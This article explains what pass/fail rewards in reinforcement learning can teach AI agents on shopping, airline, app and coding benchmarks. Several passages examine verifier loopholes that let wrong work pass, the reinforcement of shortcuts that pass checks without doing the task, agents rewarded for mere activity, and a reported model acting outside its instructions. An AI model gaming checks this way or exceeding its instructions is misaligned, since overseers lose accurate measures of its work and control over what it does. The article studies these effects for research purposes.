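Training on this reward had a mixed effect. The developers first trained a model to imitate people shopping, then continued with reinforcement learning. The average reward rose from 59.9 to 62.4, while the share of fully correct purchases went from 29.1% to 28.7%, a change that could easily be chance with 500 test requests. The agent's behavior changed more clearly. Its average attempt shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and it looked at fewer products. It matched attributes, product type and price better, but its score for options such as size and color fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

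Partial credit is a plausible cause, since a quick purchase of roughly the right thing already earns most of the reward. The training method's discount factor may also have contributed, because it can make an early reward worth more than a late one. The models were also far weaker than current ones. *SETA*'s reward for terminal tasks adds a bonus for passing every test, which gives the agent more reason to complete the task.

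WebShop cannot test for extra changes, because the attempt ends as soon as the agent clicks "Buy". In most business software, an agent can make the right change and then make others. τ-bench detects these by comparing the entire database. AppWorld instead uses several human-written assertions for each task, and the final state has to meet all of them. Some check for the change the user wanted, and others check for unwanted changes elsewhere. AppWorld has 750 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models to work together.

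Tests of the final database state can accept more than one good ending, but test writers have to think of the unwanted changes in advance. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) looked for unwanted changes that the test writers had missed. In one AppWorld task, the user has paid for a work dinner and wants to request money through Venmo from each coworker who hasn't paid their share. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the tests still passed. They check that older requests are intact and match new requests to coworkers by recipient, but they don't count the new requests.

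Abrich tried the same edit on 48 tasks from 16 templates. Repeating the last action added data in five of the templates. The tests caught the duplicate in three of these and missed it in two, the work dinner and a task that adds songs to a queue. For both, one extra assertion about the number of new records rejected every duplicate and accepted every correct solution. The tests were much better at checking the requested work itself, and rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left something out or entered a wrong value.

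Three published training methods use AppWorld tasks that include the work dinner. Their rewards depend only on the tests, so, as Abrich points out, training neither favors the duplicate nor corrects it. An agent that tends to retry when it isn't sure a payment went through would keep the habit. The error is realistic, because AppWorld's own baseline agents sent the same payment request twice in 29 failed runs. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests, so the results show that the gap exists but not how often agents make errors that the tests miss.

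The other verifier in the audit failed because it ran too late. WorkArena has agents fill in forms in ServiceNow, a business software system, and a script on the web page sets a flag if the agent changes a field it should have left alone. Submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag disappears. When the verifier ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

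Thinkingbox combines hidden checks of the final database with a record of everything the agent changed. The reward is the product of all the checks for a task, so a single failed check makes it 0. In one scenario, a new employee wants to sign up for the rest of their onboarding courses. The agent has to find the missing courses, add them, and leave the support ticket open until the employee has finished them. The agent fails if it enrolls the employee twice in the same course or closes the ticket early. In 30 of the 507 tasks, the agent's final message is also graded.

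The four environments handle extra changes differently:

| Environment | What earns full reward | What happens if the agent also changes something else |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | The purchase meets every stated requirement | The attempt ends at the purchase, so the agent cannot |
| τ-bench | The database equals the target and the messages contain the required strings | The attempt fails |
| AppWorld | The final state meets every assertion | The attempt fails if an assertion covers the change |
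| Thinkingbox | The attempt passes every check for the task | The attempt fails if a check covers the change |

τ-bench's method catches every extra write without anyone having to predict it, but it needs a single correct ending. Assertions allow several endings, but a forgotten assertion leaves a gap. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench also use assertions, so an agent that fixed the customer's connection and made a needless change to their account would lose nothing unless an assertion covered it.

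### Tasks that an idle agent passes

Comparing databases works poorly when the right response is to change nothing. For example, if an airline customer wants a refund that the rules forbid, the agent should refuse. The target database is then identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing also matches it.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, measured how often this happens in τ²-bench. They took 146 airline and banking tasks and built attempts whose correctness they knew in advance. For each task, they ran the reference solution, the same solution with a harmless addition such as an extra lookup, an empty attempt, and near misses that skipped one step or changed one value slightly. A sound verifier should accept the first two and reject the rest.

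| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The verifier judged every attempt correctly | 89 |
| The verifier rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| The reference solution changes nothing, so the empty attempt passes the database comparison | 24 |

All 24 tasks in the last row are airline tasks. τ²-bench launched with 50 airline tasks, so 24 is almost half of a domain that size. One of the 24 also requires the agent's messages to contain a particular piece of information. Nothing else counts on the other 23, and the empty attempt gets full marks on them.

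An agent that gives in and issues the forbidden refund still fails these tasks, but the reward is the same for good and bad refusals. Suppose three of eight attempts issue the refund and five do not. Each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.77, whether the agent checked the booking and explained the rule, gave a false reason, or just apologized until the customer left. Training on such tasks alone would teach the agent to avoid writing to the database. Other tasks encourage writes, so what the agent learns about when to act depends on the mix of tasks.

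On the 33 tasks where the verifier accepted any near misses, it rejected 53% of near misses on average. An agent that skips one required step or gets one value slightly wrong would therefore pass about half the time on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues built the near misses mechanically from the solutions, so agents may make different mistakes.

A database comparison can check the steps an agent took if those steps leave a record. In one banking task, a customer asks whether she has spent enough to get her card's annual fee back. The agent must verify her identity before helping her, and a tool logs the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a successful attempt and removed only the logging call and its result. The customer still gave her date of birth and address in the conversation, but the database no longer showed a verification, so the verifier rejected the attempt. Mei Davis's confirmation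 leaves no such record in τ-bench, so a database comparison cannot detect when it is missing.

### Good endings that the answer key leaves out

None of the 146 verifiers rejected a correct solution that included a harmless addition. This is weak evidence against false negatives, because all of these attempts took the same route as the reference. They are not evidence about whether the verifiers accept another route that the rules allow but that ends with a different database.

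The airline in τ-bench does not allow changes to basic economy tickets, but it lets customers cancel them within 24 hours of booking. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and the agent offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one. Suppose the person writing the answer key had overlooked the 24-hour rule and decided that the agent should refuse, making the target an unchanged database. If one of eight attempts canceled the ticket and booked a new one while the other seven refused, that attempt would get −2.65 and each refusal +0.38, so training would discourage the best answer the customer could get.

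Repeated trial runs can expose such an oversight only if the model finds the other route. GPT-4 Turbo may have missed some routes that a newer model would find, so answer keys can become less reliable as agents improve. A test suite for code has the same weakness when it requires one particular implementation. But very different code can often pass a good test, whereas a cancelled and rebooked ticket will never match an untouched one when final database states are compared.

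Writing and checking these answer keys by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model write verifiers from the task description and the environment's starting data, without seeing the reference solution. Their system, Veritas, gives the model a description of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of domain rules to consult, and principles for writing checks. If the conversation and the database disagree, the verifier relies on the database, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

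They compared the generated verifiers with the official ones on 58 of the τ²-bench tasks that had passed their audit. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Veritas reached 0.79. With the same model, the best of seven general-purpose agent programs reached 0.73 and the worst 0.16. Veritas's lead over the best program is small compared with the variation between repeated runs of one program, which differed by up to 0.08. Without the domain rules, agreement fell to 0.47, because task descriptions seldom mention obligations such as verifying a customer's identity.

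The generated verifiers were usually too strict, whereas the official ones were too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifiers from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Without the writing principles, the model added more checks to its τ²-bench verifiers, which then rejected more correct attempts, and agreement dropped to 0.25. An agent trained with such strict verifiers would often get a reward of 0 for good work. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the generated verifiers in training.

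## Which behaviors such a reward can teach in principle

A test suite runs on the repository that an agent leaves behind, and a database comparison uses only the final records. Neither takes into account how the agent got there. This limits what training on the result can teach, and a short argument shows where the limit lies:

1. The reward depends only on the evidence that the verifier reads.
2. Two attempts that leave the same evidence therefore get the same reward.
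3. So training systematically favors a behavior only if, on the training tasks, that behavior raises the chance of passing.

Almost by definition, the reward depends only on the evidence the verifier checks. For coding tasks, *The Verification Horizon* points out that tests can confirm that a patch passes but not that the agent produced it by legitimate means. In mathematics, *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes a verifier that scores only the final answer, even if the response contains pages of reasoning. The evidence can also include more than the final state. τ-bench searches the agent's messages for required strings, and a banking task in τ²-bench keeps a log of identity checks. The same behavior can therefore affect the reward in one environment but not in another.

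Suppose two attempts end with the same Thursday flight for the same customer, but in one the agent states the price and waits for the customer to agree, while in the other it books at once. Both leave the same row in the database, so both earn a reward of 1. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that on most benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that asked.

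Two attempts that end with the same evidence get the same reward, even if the agent behaved differently along the way. The reward can still teach a behavior if that behavior changes how often attempts end with the right evidence.

### When a behavior earns credit

Take any behavior that an observer could recognize in a trajectory, such as asking a question. Let p be the share of attempts that show it, a the pass rate of those attempts, and b the pass rate of the rest. The average reward in a large group is then pa + (1 − p)b. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's formula gives these average advantages:

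- attempts with the behavior: (1 − p)(a − b) / σ
- attempts without it: −p(a − b) / σ

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived these formulas for correct reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They assume that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning, so a is greater than b. Under this assumption, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely even though the verifier never checks the reasoning. The algebra uses only the two pass rates, so it also applies to asking, confirming or running the tests.

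*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same relationship for agents that search for documents before they answer a question. In a group of n attempts, the advantages of the attempts that retrieve a passage containing the answer add up to np(1 − p)(a − b)/σ. If some attempts retrieve such a passage and others don't, every factor except a − b is positive, so the total has the same sign as a − b. Liu and colleagues caution that this is a total of advantages; the change in the model's weights also depends on how strongly each token's probability responds.

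A reward can therefore teach a behavior under three conditions:

- The training tasks call for it. A shop agent can't learn to sort out a double charge if no customer in training has one.
- It changes the result. The domain policy may require a confirmation before every booking, but the reward teaches this only if attempts with a confirmation pass more often.
- The model already shows it sometimes. If no attempt does, p is 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

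*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares training to natural selection. In its mathematical model, kinds of answers that score above average become more common, and kinds that are absent at the start never appear. Real language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice learning a behavior depends on whether it appears among the sampled attempts.

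Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two models of about 3 billion parameters identical training on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Afterward, the Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and the Llama model about 30%. Before training, Qwen had often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama seldom did. When the researchers first trained Llama to imitate examples of this behavior, it then improved as much as Qwen. This worked even when every example ended in a wrong answer, so Llama had needed examples of the behavior, not correct solutions.

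### Asking which flight to cancel

Suppose a customer with four reservations to Denver asks to cancel "my Denver flight." The answer key names one of them, and nothing in the database indicates which. The agent can cancel any of the four without error, so it passes 25% of the time if it guesses. If it asks which one, it passes 90% of the time, because the simulated user gives a confused answer in the other 10%.

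If the agent asks in a quarter of its attempts, the average reward is about 0.41 and σ is about 0.49. A lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.19, the same as a success after a question. But three out of four guesses fail, and each failure gets −0.84. Attempts with a question average +0.99 and attempts without one average −0.33, so training makes asking more common.

Verifier errors weaken this effect. If the verifier passes 10% of wrong results and fails 10% of right ones, the pass rates become 82% when the agent asks a question and 30% when it doesn't, so the difference shrinks from 65 points to 52. Rad and colleagues show that, in general, verifier errors multiply the difference by 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). Learning slows as this factor falls toward zero and reverses if it becomes negative. They found the same turning point when they added random errors to the rewards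 of a small model learning to write Python. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely with and without the behavior. A shortcut that reliably produces false positives violates this assumption, and training reinforces it because it raises the pass rate.

If the request includes the reservation code, the agent can pass every time without asking a question. Asking then can't raise its reward, and could lower it if the simulated user contradicts the code. Many coding tasks are meant to be like this, with all the necessary information in the issue and nobody to ask. Trinh and colleagues instead built tasks that models could pass at most 5% of the time without asking.

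When a training set mixes clear and unclear requests, an agent that can tell them apart can learn to ask for clarification only when it needs to. If it can't tell them apart, whether it learns to ask depends on the share of unclear requests. Suppose asking raises the pass rate by 65 points on unclear requests and lowers it by 2 points on clear ones. Asking then raises the overall pass rate if more than about 3% of requests are unclear. GRPO's division by σ raises the share needed for training to favor asking, because it gives extra weight to tasks that almost every attempt passes.

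### Confirming before a booking

The airline's domain policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get a yes before making it. Suppose the agent does this in half of its attempts and passes 90% of the time whether or not it does. Then a − b is zero, and the average advantage is zero for both kinds of attempt. The reward therefore creates no incentive for the agent to ask for confirmation more or less often, even though the policy requires it.

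Suppose the extra turn derails 2% of the conversations that include it, perhaps because the simulated user raises a new request or ends the conversation early. The pass rate with a confirmation drops to 88.2%. Attempts that confirm get an average advantage of −0.03, and attempts that don't get +0.03. Random variation would hide so small a difference in any single group of eight. Even with about 600 attempts of each kind, the 1.8-point difference would equal only one standard error. But the average effect is always in the same direction, so it can accumulate over a training run with many thousands of attempts.

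Confirmation can also raise the pass rate, because a customer who hears the details may notice that the agent is about to book the wrong date. If customers caught half of the agent's mistakes, the pass rate with a confirmation would be 95%, and training would favor confirming. A developer could also add a tool that logs the customer's agreement and have the verifier check the log.

Training can change an agent's habits even when pass rates are equal. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyze, several kinds of correct answer compete, and the one that is most common at the start eventually replaces the rest because it gets more of the updates that follow a success. By this logic, an agent that starts out confirming in 60% of its attempts could end up always confirming, and one that starts at 40% could stop, whether or not confirming is worthwhile. The model treats each kind of answer as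 separate, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

### Other ways that training changes behavior

An agent may confirm, apologize or write tidy code because earlier training taught it to. A reward that doesn't depend on these habits may leave them in place, and GRPO's penalty for drift helps preserve them when developers use it. The habits can still fade. Gandhi and colleagues gave a model examples of four useful behaviors before reinforcement learning, which then strengthened two of them and weakened the other two, planning intermediate goals and working backward from the target. But the weakened behaviors persisted when the examples combined them only with backtracking. Inherited habits don't refute the argument, which concerns what the reward adds, but they make it hard to tell where a finished model's behavior came from.

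Training also reinforces steps that occur in successful attempts but don't contribute to the success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, still describes applying a single outcome reward to the whole trajectory as the standard method. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found that, early in training on ALFWorld's household tasks, about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not advance the task, while 22% of the steps in failed attempts did.

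Over many attempts, the reward's effects on useless steps mostly cancel out if those steps occur at random, but not if they regularly accompany a useful step. Suppose running the tests raises an agent's pass rate from 30% to 80%, and the agent runs them in half of its attempts. Four in five of those attempts also end with a long summary, compared with one in five of the rest. The summary has no effect on the code, yet attempts with one pass 70% of the time and attempts without one pass 40% of the time, so training reinforces long summaries. Once every attempt runs the tests, this difference disappears and training stops reinforcing the summaries, but the agent may keep writing them. The argument therefore holds only if "raises the chance of passing" includes behaviors that are correlated with passing but don't cause it.

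Turn limits affect behavior that the verifier never examines. Cheng and colleagues allow up to 50 steps and count an attempt that exceeds the limit as a failure, so every extra question or check uses up part of the allowance. This lowers the pass rate of long attempts, an effect the formula already covers. A length penalty, by contrast, changes the reward itself, so two attempts with the same final state can score differently. If only one of eight passing attempts includes a confirmation, and that attempt loses 0.01 for its length, standard GRPO discourages confirming as strongly as it would discourage the only failed booking in a group of eight.

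The argument also covers only the training tasks, and what an agent learns there may not carry over to other tasks. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model to find several inputs that make a short program produce a given output. On new tasks of the same difficulty, the model worked backward through the program in 85% of its attempts and got about 90% of the answers right. On three harder test sets, it worked backward less than half the time and otherwise tried combinations by brute force. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the hardest set.

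They then trained another copy on an equal mix of these tasks and tasks with only one valid input. It did about as well on the original kind of task but worked backward nearly twice as often on the harder ones. Two training sets can therefore produce similar pass rates on one kind of task but different habits on another. Similarly, an agent that learns to ask questions in booking tasks might or might not start asking them in coding tasks, and its training rewards would not show which.

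### What counts as evidence

To find out what a reward taught, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training on it. Comparing two training runs that differ only in the reward is better, because it rules out the effects of other parts of the training method. A test of a finished model can show that an agent passes despite skipping confirmations, which means the reward would miss the omission, but it can't show that the reward caused it.

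Liu and colleagues tested a search agent before and after training it with a reward given mainly for correct answers. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 14% to 37%. The share of correct answers backed by a retrieved document stayed about the same on average, but on one set it fell from 84% to 43%. Testing the agent only after training would not have revealed this drop.

Studies have found different results on whether training on final answers also improves a model's reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that it made a model's mathematical reasoning correct more often. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), similar training raised accuracy on questions that combine text and images, but not the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the model's reasoning. Both results are consistent with the formula, since faulty reasoning may reach the right answer more often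 on some kinds of question than on others.

Correlations from training logs are weaker evidence. In *The Verification Horizon*, coding attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But these figures pool attempts at different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If agents mostly retrieve solutions for easy tasks, retrieval would appear to help even if it made no difference.

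Trinh and colleagues improved a model's questions by rewarding good questions directly. This shows that a model can learn to ask better questions, but not that a pass/fail reward would teach it to.

The table applies the argument to an agent that trains on pass or fail alone. Its entries are predictions, not findings.

| Behavior | Expect reinforcement if | Expect no effect, or discouragement, if |
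|---|---|---|
| Looking things up with tools | passing depends on the facts and some attempts skip the lookup | every attempt already includes the lookup |
| Continuing after an error | another try can still turn a failure into a pass | the extra turns run into the limit |
| Checking the work before finishing | the agent finds and fixes mistakes that would fail the attempt | the verifier ignores those mistakes |
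| Passing the checks without doing the task | a shortcut works and the agent sometimes finds it | the shortcut fails |
| Asking for missing information | the answer affects the result and someone can give it | the instructions are complete or nobody can answer |
| Confirming before a booking | customers catch mistakes or the verifier checks for their agreement | the pass rate is the same without it, or the extra turn lowers it |
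| Reporting truthfully | the verifier checks the relevant facts in the message | the verifier reads only the final state |
| Refusing or stopping | the correct final state is an unchanged database | every training task requires a change |
| Writing maintainable code | clean code helps the agent pass the tests | messy code passes just as often |
| Influencing the customer | a different reply can turn a failure into a pass | the customer's replies don't affect the result |

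## Tool use and persistence

Tool use in these tasks means choosing the right call, filling in its arguments correctly, and looking up the relevant data before changing anything. To move a customer to a Thursday flight, the airline agent must look up the right reservation code and flight number, then pass them to the rebooking tool. A mistake in any of these steps usually produces the wrong final state, so an outcome reward should reinforce good tool use.

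Persistence means continuing after an error or a failed attempt and using what was learned from it. If a date function still crashes after the first edit, a persistent agent reads the new error message and changes its fix. An agent that runs the same command five times and gets the same error is repeating itself. Either agent can exceed the task's limits, such as a cap on turns or on the amount of text the model can process. Persistence, repetition and overrunning a limit all make attempts longer, so a rise in the average number of turns is weak evidence that an agent has become more persistent.

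### Training runs on coding tasks

Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 7,249 Python tasks, filtered from a pool of 21,336 partly by running each task's tests 50 times and dropping tasks with inconsistent results. At first the model often wrote tool commands in the wrong format. An imitation stage before reinforcement learning left out badly formatted turns and brought the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 20.5%.

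Reinforcement learning with ten attempts per task then raised the score to 35.7%. A second stage doubled the turn limit and extended the context from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens, and the score reached 39.0%. The share of problems that the agent solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% after imitation to 58.4%, so training let it solve more problems, not just solve the same ones more consistently. The agent also improved on newer tasks outside the training set, from 22.5% to 35.0% on tasks from May 2025 and from 21.0% to 31.7% on tasks from June.

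The reward in this run was the test result minus a penalty for long attempts. The penalty rose linearly from 0 at a threshold number of turns to 1 at the turn limit. With a threshold of 40 and a limit of 80, for example, a fix that passed at turn 60 would earn 0.5, and one that passed at turn 80 would earn 0, the same as a quick failure. The agent therefore had an incentive to keep trying only while another turn was likely enough to help.

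DeepSWE, another coding agent from 2025, was built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B. In a comparison by Golubev and colleagues, its score on the same benchmark rose from 23.0% to 42.2% with reinforcement learning and no imitation of a stronger model.

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer tasks, only 817. When an attempt failed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote hints about the plan, the error and where to edit, and the agent tried again. The tests then sorted the attempts into passes and failures. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of attempts at the same task to make the passing one more likely relative to the failing one. The score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 9.4% to 22.4%.

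The hints raised the average number of successful attempts across the 817 tasks from 138 to 165. The final score was 19.8% without hinted attempts in the DPO data, and 20.8% when the model imitated passing attempts without DPO. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between these methods could be due to chance. Claude also produced some of the training attempts, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger model.

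This experiment provides little evidence about persistence because Da and colleagues' agent finds the code to change and then writes a patch, without repeated rounds of editing and testing. The gain could come entirely from better choices of file and edit.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, with roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. Training cost $2.6 million for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The tasks covered coding, general work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. Xiaomi measured coding on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark separate from the 2025 agent of the same name.

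| Run | Reward or training signal | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, 72B | Tests, minus a length penalty | 11.4% (20.5% after imitation) | 39.0% |
| Da and colleagues, 72B | Pairs of passing and failing attempts, some with hints | 9.4% | 22.4% |
| Xiaomi, Pro | Tests, plus comparisons by a grading agent | 58.4 | 72.6 |
| Xiaomi, Flash | Tests, plus comparisons by a grading agent | 48.7 | 65.7 |

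The first two runs used SWE-bench Verified, so their scores are not comparable with Xiaomi's. Xiaomi's reward also used a grading agent that compared attempts at the same task and favored better and shorter solutions, even among those that passed the tests. The gains show that reinforcement learning still helps a strong coding model, but not how much the tests contributed.

### Longer attempts and repeated commands

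In the second stage of their run, Golubev and colleagues measured behavior as well as scores on 50 benchmark problems. The average number of steps grew significantly, and more attempts ended with the agent submitting a patch. Training may have caused these changes, but the turn limit had also just doubled, which by itself allows longer attempts and gives more of them time to finish. The researchers did not publish a run with the higher limit and no further training, which would have separated the two effects.

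Training can also encourage repetition. Developers often discard attempts that exceed the model's context length, to keep noise out of the reward. In one reported run, the agent was often stuck in a loop in those attempts, so discarding them removed the examples that would have taught it to avoid looping.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the date bug pass, three submit a bad fix, and three repeat a command until the context is full. If the looping attempts count as failures, each gets an advantage of −0.58 and the repeated commands become less likely. If the developer discards them, the algorithm compares only the other five, so the loops have no direct effect on the model. Golubev and colleagues report that looping can then become more frequent during training, though they give no counts.

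In the airline attempts that Modecrua and colleagues analyzed, tool errors occurred in 88% of failing attempts and 12% of passing ones. Agents therefore sometimes recovered from an error and completed the task. The figures come from one collection of training attempts, so they do not show whether recovery improved during training.

### Training runs on customer service tasks

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, a year before Modecrua and colleagues described their own results as the first of this kind. The reward in *MUA-RL* was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed τ-bench's check for required information in the agent's messages because they found that it interfered with learning the right tool calls.

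They first trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate about 2,000 example conversations. Reinforcement learning followed, with eight attempts per task, GPT-4o as the customer, and a limit of 30 turns. The table gives the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on τ²-bench, including those of a version that skipped imitation:

| Domain | Original model | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
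|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 50.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| Airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| Telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 28.3 |

The third column of scores is the clearest evidence here that a pass/fail reward can teach tool use in customer service. The airline score rose by 17.5 points without example conversations to copy. The shop and airline domains are updated versions of those in the training tasks, so these scores do not measure how well the skill transfers to a new business. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which neither stage trained on, reinforcement learning alone added only 3.3 points.

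During training, the average attempt grew longer at first and then settled at 21 to 23 turns, while the length of the agent's responses hardly changed. The agent failed all eight attempts on a shrinking share of tasks and passed all eight on a growing share, so it was becoming more reliable as well as more capable on the training tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to more structured exchanges with the user and the database, but they do not report which kinds of turn were added.

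Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, broke tool use into parts and rewarded each one. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 13,517 examples, using live servers with 343 tools. The reward combines five scores:

- whether each call is well formed and runs without an error;
- whether the calls cover the required steps in the right order;
- whether the agent chose tools that the reference solution uses;
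- whether the argument values match the reference solution;
- a penalty for too many calls.

The penalty is needed because rewarding an agent for covering the required steps encourages extra calls. An agent that isn't sure which tool it needs can try several, and each call is another chance to match a required step. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore allow 1.5 times as many calls as the reference solution uses, rounded up. A task with four reference calls has a limit of six, which allows two extra lookups or retries. The penalty grows with each call over the limit.

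Average scores on τ²-bench rose by 3.5 to 6.8 points. The researchers also trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward changed. Without the score for argument values, the model scored 4.2 points lower on τ²-bench than with the full reward. With no allowance for extra calls, it scored 3.1 points lower, which suggests that penalizing every extra call can discourage useful ones. During training, the penalties shrank toward zero for three of the four models as those models learned to make fewer unnecessary calls. These results support programmatic rewards for tool use, but the reward scores individual calls, so it is not a pure outcome reward.

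### How a bonus for lookups can discourage them

Modecrua and colleagues tried rewarding each turn, with 1.0 for an exact match with a target action, 0.3 for a lookup, 0.1 for any other database write, and −0.1 for an error. They kept the outcome reward and used a turn-level version of GRPO that compares attempts at each turn position. With these turn rewards, the method could discourage lookups, even though the 0.3 reward was meant to encourage them.

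Suppose four agents attempt the same rebooking and all look up the reservation at turn 3. Each earns a bonus of 0.3, which equals the average, so the lookup's advantage is zero. If two of the agents later book the wrong flight, each gets an outcome advantage of −1, which the algorithm also adds to every earlier turn. Training on those two attempts then makes the lookup less likely, even though it was correct.

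In the training data, the bonus contributed an average advantage of about +0.05 to lookups, while the outcome contributed about −0.87 in failing attempts. Modecrua and colleagues report a combined figure of −0.65 for lookups. In passing attempts the outcome term is positive and reinforces lookups, so the net effect depends on how many lookups occur in passing and failing attempts.

Iterative Reward Calibration uses data to correct the bonuses. The developer collects attempts, measures how strongly each type of call is associated with success, and sets its reward accordingly. Lookups were about equally common in passing and failing attempts, so their bonus became zero. Writes that matched no target action occurred mostly in failing attempts, so their reward changed from +0.1 to −0.1. The developer then checks that the resulting advantages have the intended sign and repeats the process if they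 do not.

The repair also changes how credit reaches earlier turns. For turn k of an attempt with K turns, the new advantage is:

A(k) = N[r(k) + 0.9 r(k+1) + 0.9² r(k+2) + … + 0.9^(K−k) o] + 0.3 A_outcome

Here r is the reward at each turn, o is the final outcome, and N compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task. A_outcome is the ordinary pass/fail advantage. A lookup just before a correct booking now receives 0.9 of the booking's reward before the comparison, even though the lookup earns no reward of its own. A mistake 20 turns later affects the lookup's total much less, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. In the researchers' analysis, no type of call was then pushed in the wrong direction.

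The scores for their 30-billion-parameter model show how much the details of training matter:

| Training method | Airline score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 58.0% |
| Standard GRPO, outcome reward only | 54.0% |
| Turn-level GRPO, outcome reward only | 68.0% |
| Turn-level GRPO, original bonuses | 54.0% |
| New advantage formula, original bonuses | 56.5% |
| Iterative Reward Calibration | 69.5% |

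The calibrated version beat the better outcome-only run by 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200, which could easily be chance. The results therefore provide little evidence that the repaired bonuses are better than no bonuses. They are also weak evidence that suppressed lookups caused the earlier loss. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the 14-point gap to advantages with the wrong sign, another 25% to updates spread over uninformative turns, and the rest to the learning rate.

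In one task the researchers describe, the original model took 56 turns and failed, while the trained model took 28 and succeeded. A shorter attempt can therefore reflect better tool use. But the researchers also count fewer confirmation steps as an improvement, even though the airline's domain policy requires confirmation.

### A coding run that stopped improving

Training with an outcome reward requires some successes to start with. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a run that had too few. A 14-billion-parameter model worked on about 280 SWE-bench tasks through shell commands and received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 if they failed. Within about 30 updates, its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens, and its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen from 0.42 to 0.03.

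Over five further versions, Verma added limits on how quickly the model could change, lowered the learning rate, and gave partial rewards for activity. The last version stayed stable for 146 updates but did not learn to fix more bugs. Its average reward fell from about 0.196 near the start to 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

The partial rewards solved the problem of identical scores by giving credit for actions like running commands and producing a diff (a record of edits), so attempts that fixed nothing could still score differently. But the agent learned to be active rather than to repair code. Verma considers the scarcity of successes the main cause of the failure, followed by these misdirected rewards and the model's limited ability. The small number of tasks and the difficulty of crediting individual turns also contributed.

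This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the possible causes. The successful run by Golubev and colleagues used a larger model, about 25 times as many tasks, and an imitation stage that nearly doubled the success rate before reinforcement learning began. Verma's final version also limited the agent to ten turns. That leaves little room to find a bug, edit the code, read an error and try again, so the limit may have prevented the persistence the task required.

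### When the right decision is to stop

Persistence does not always help. For example, hidden tests may require a function name that the agent has no way of knowing. In one attempt, the agent may explain that the task lacks necessary information, while in another it may submit a careless guess. If all eight attempts fail, both get an advantage of 0, so training does not reinforce the sensible refusal to guess.

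On solvable tasks, a binary reward discourages stopping. If three of eight attempts pass and the agent gives up on another, that attempt gets an advantage of −0.77. An agent that cannot tell hard tasks from impossible ones therefore learns to continue with both, because any chance of passing is worth more than a certain 0. Golubev and colleagues write that the binary reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost". They suggest training the agent to estimate its confidence, so that it can stop when success is unlikely. An agent that never learned to stop may also look for ways around its restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a long-running model had acted outside its instructions.

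Common ways of making training more efficient do not solve this. Golubev and colleagues dropped tasks that were never solved, and Xiaomi drops groups in which every attempt fails. Both filters also remove many of the cases in which stopping would be right. A length penalty does distinguish between failed attempts, since shorter ones lose less, but it favors a quick, careless patch as much as an honest explanation.

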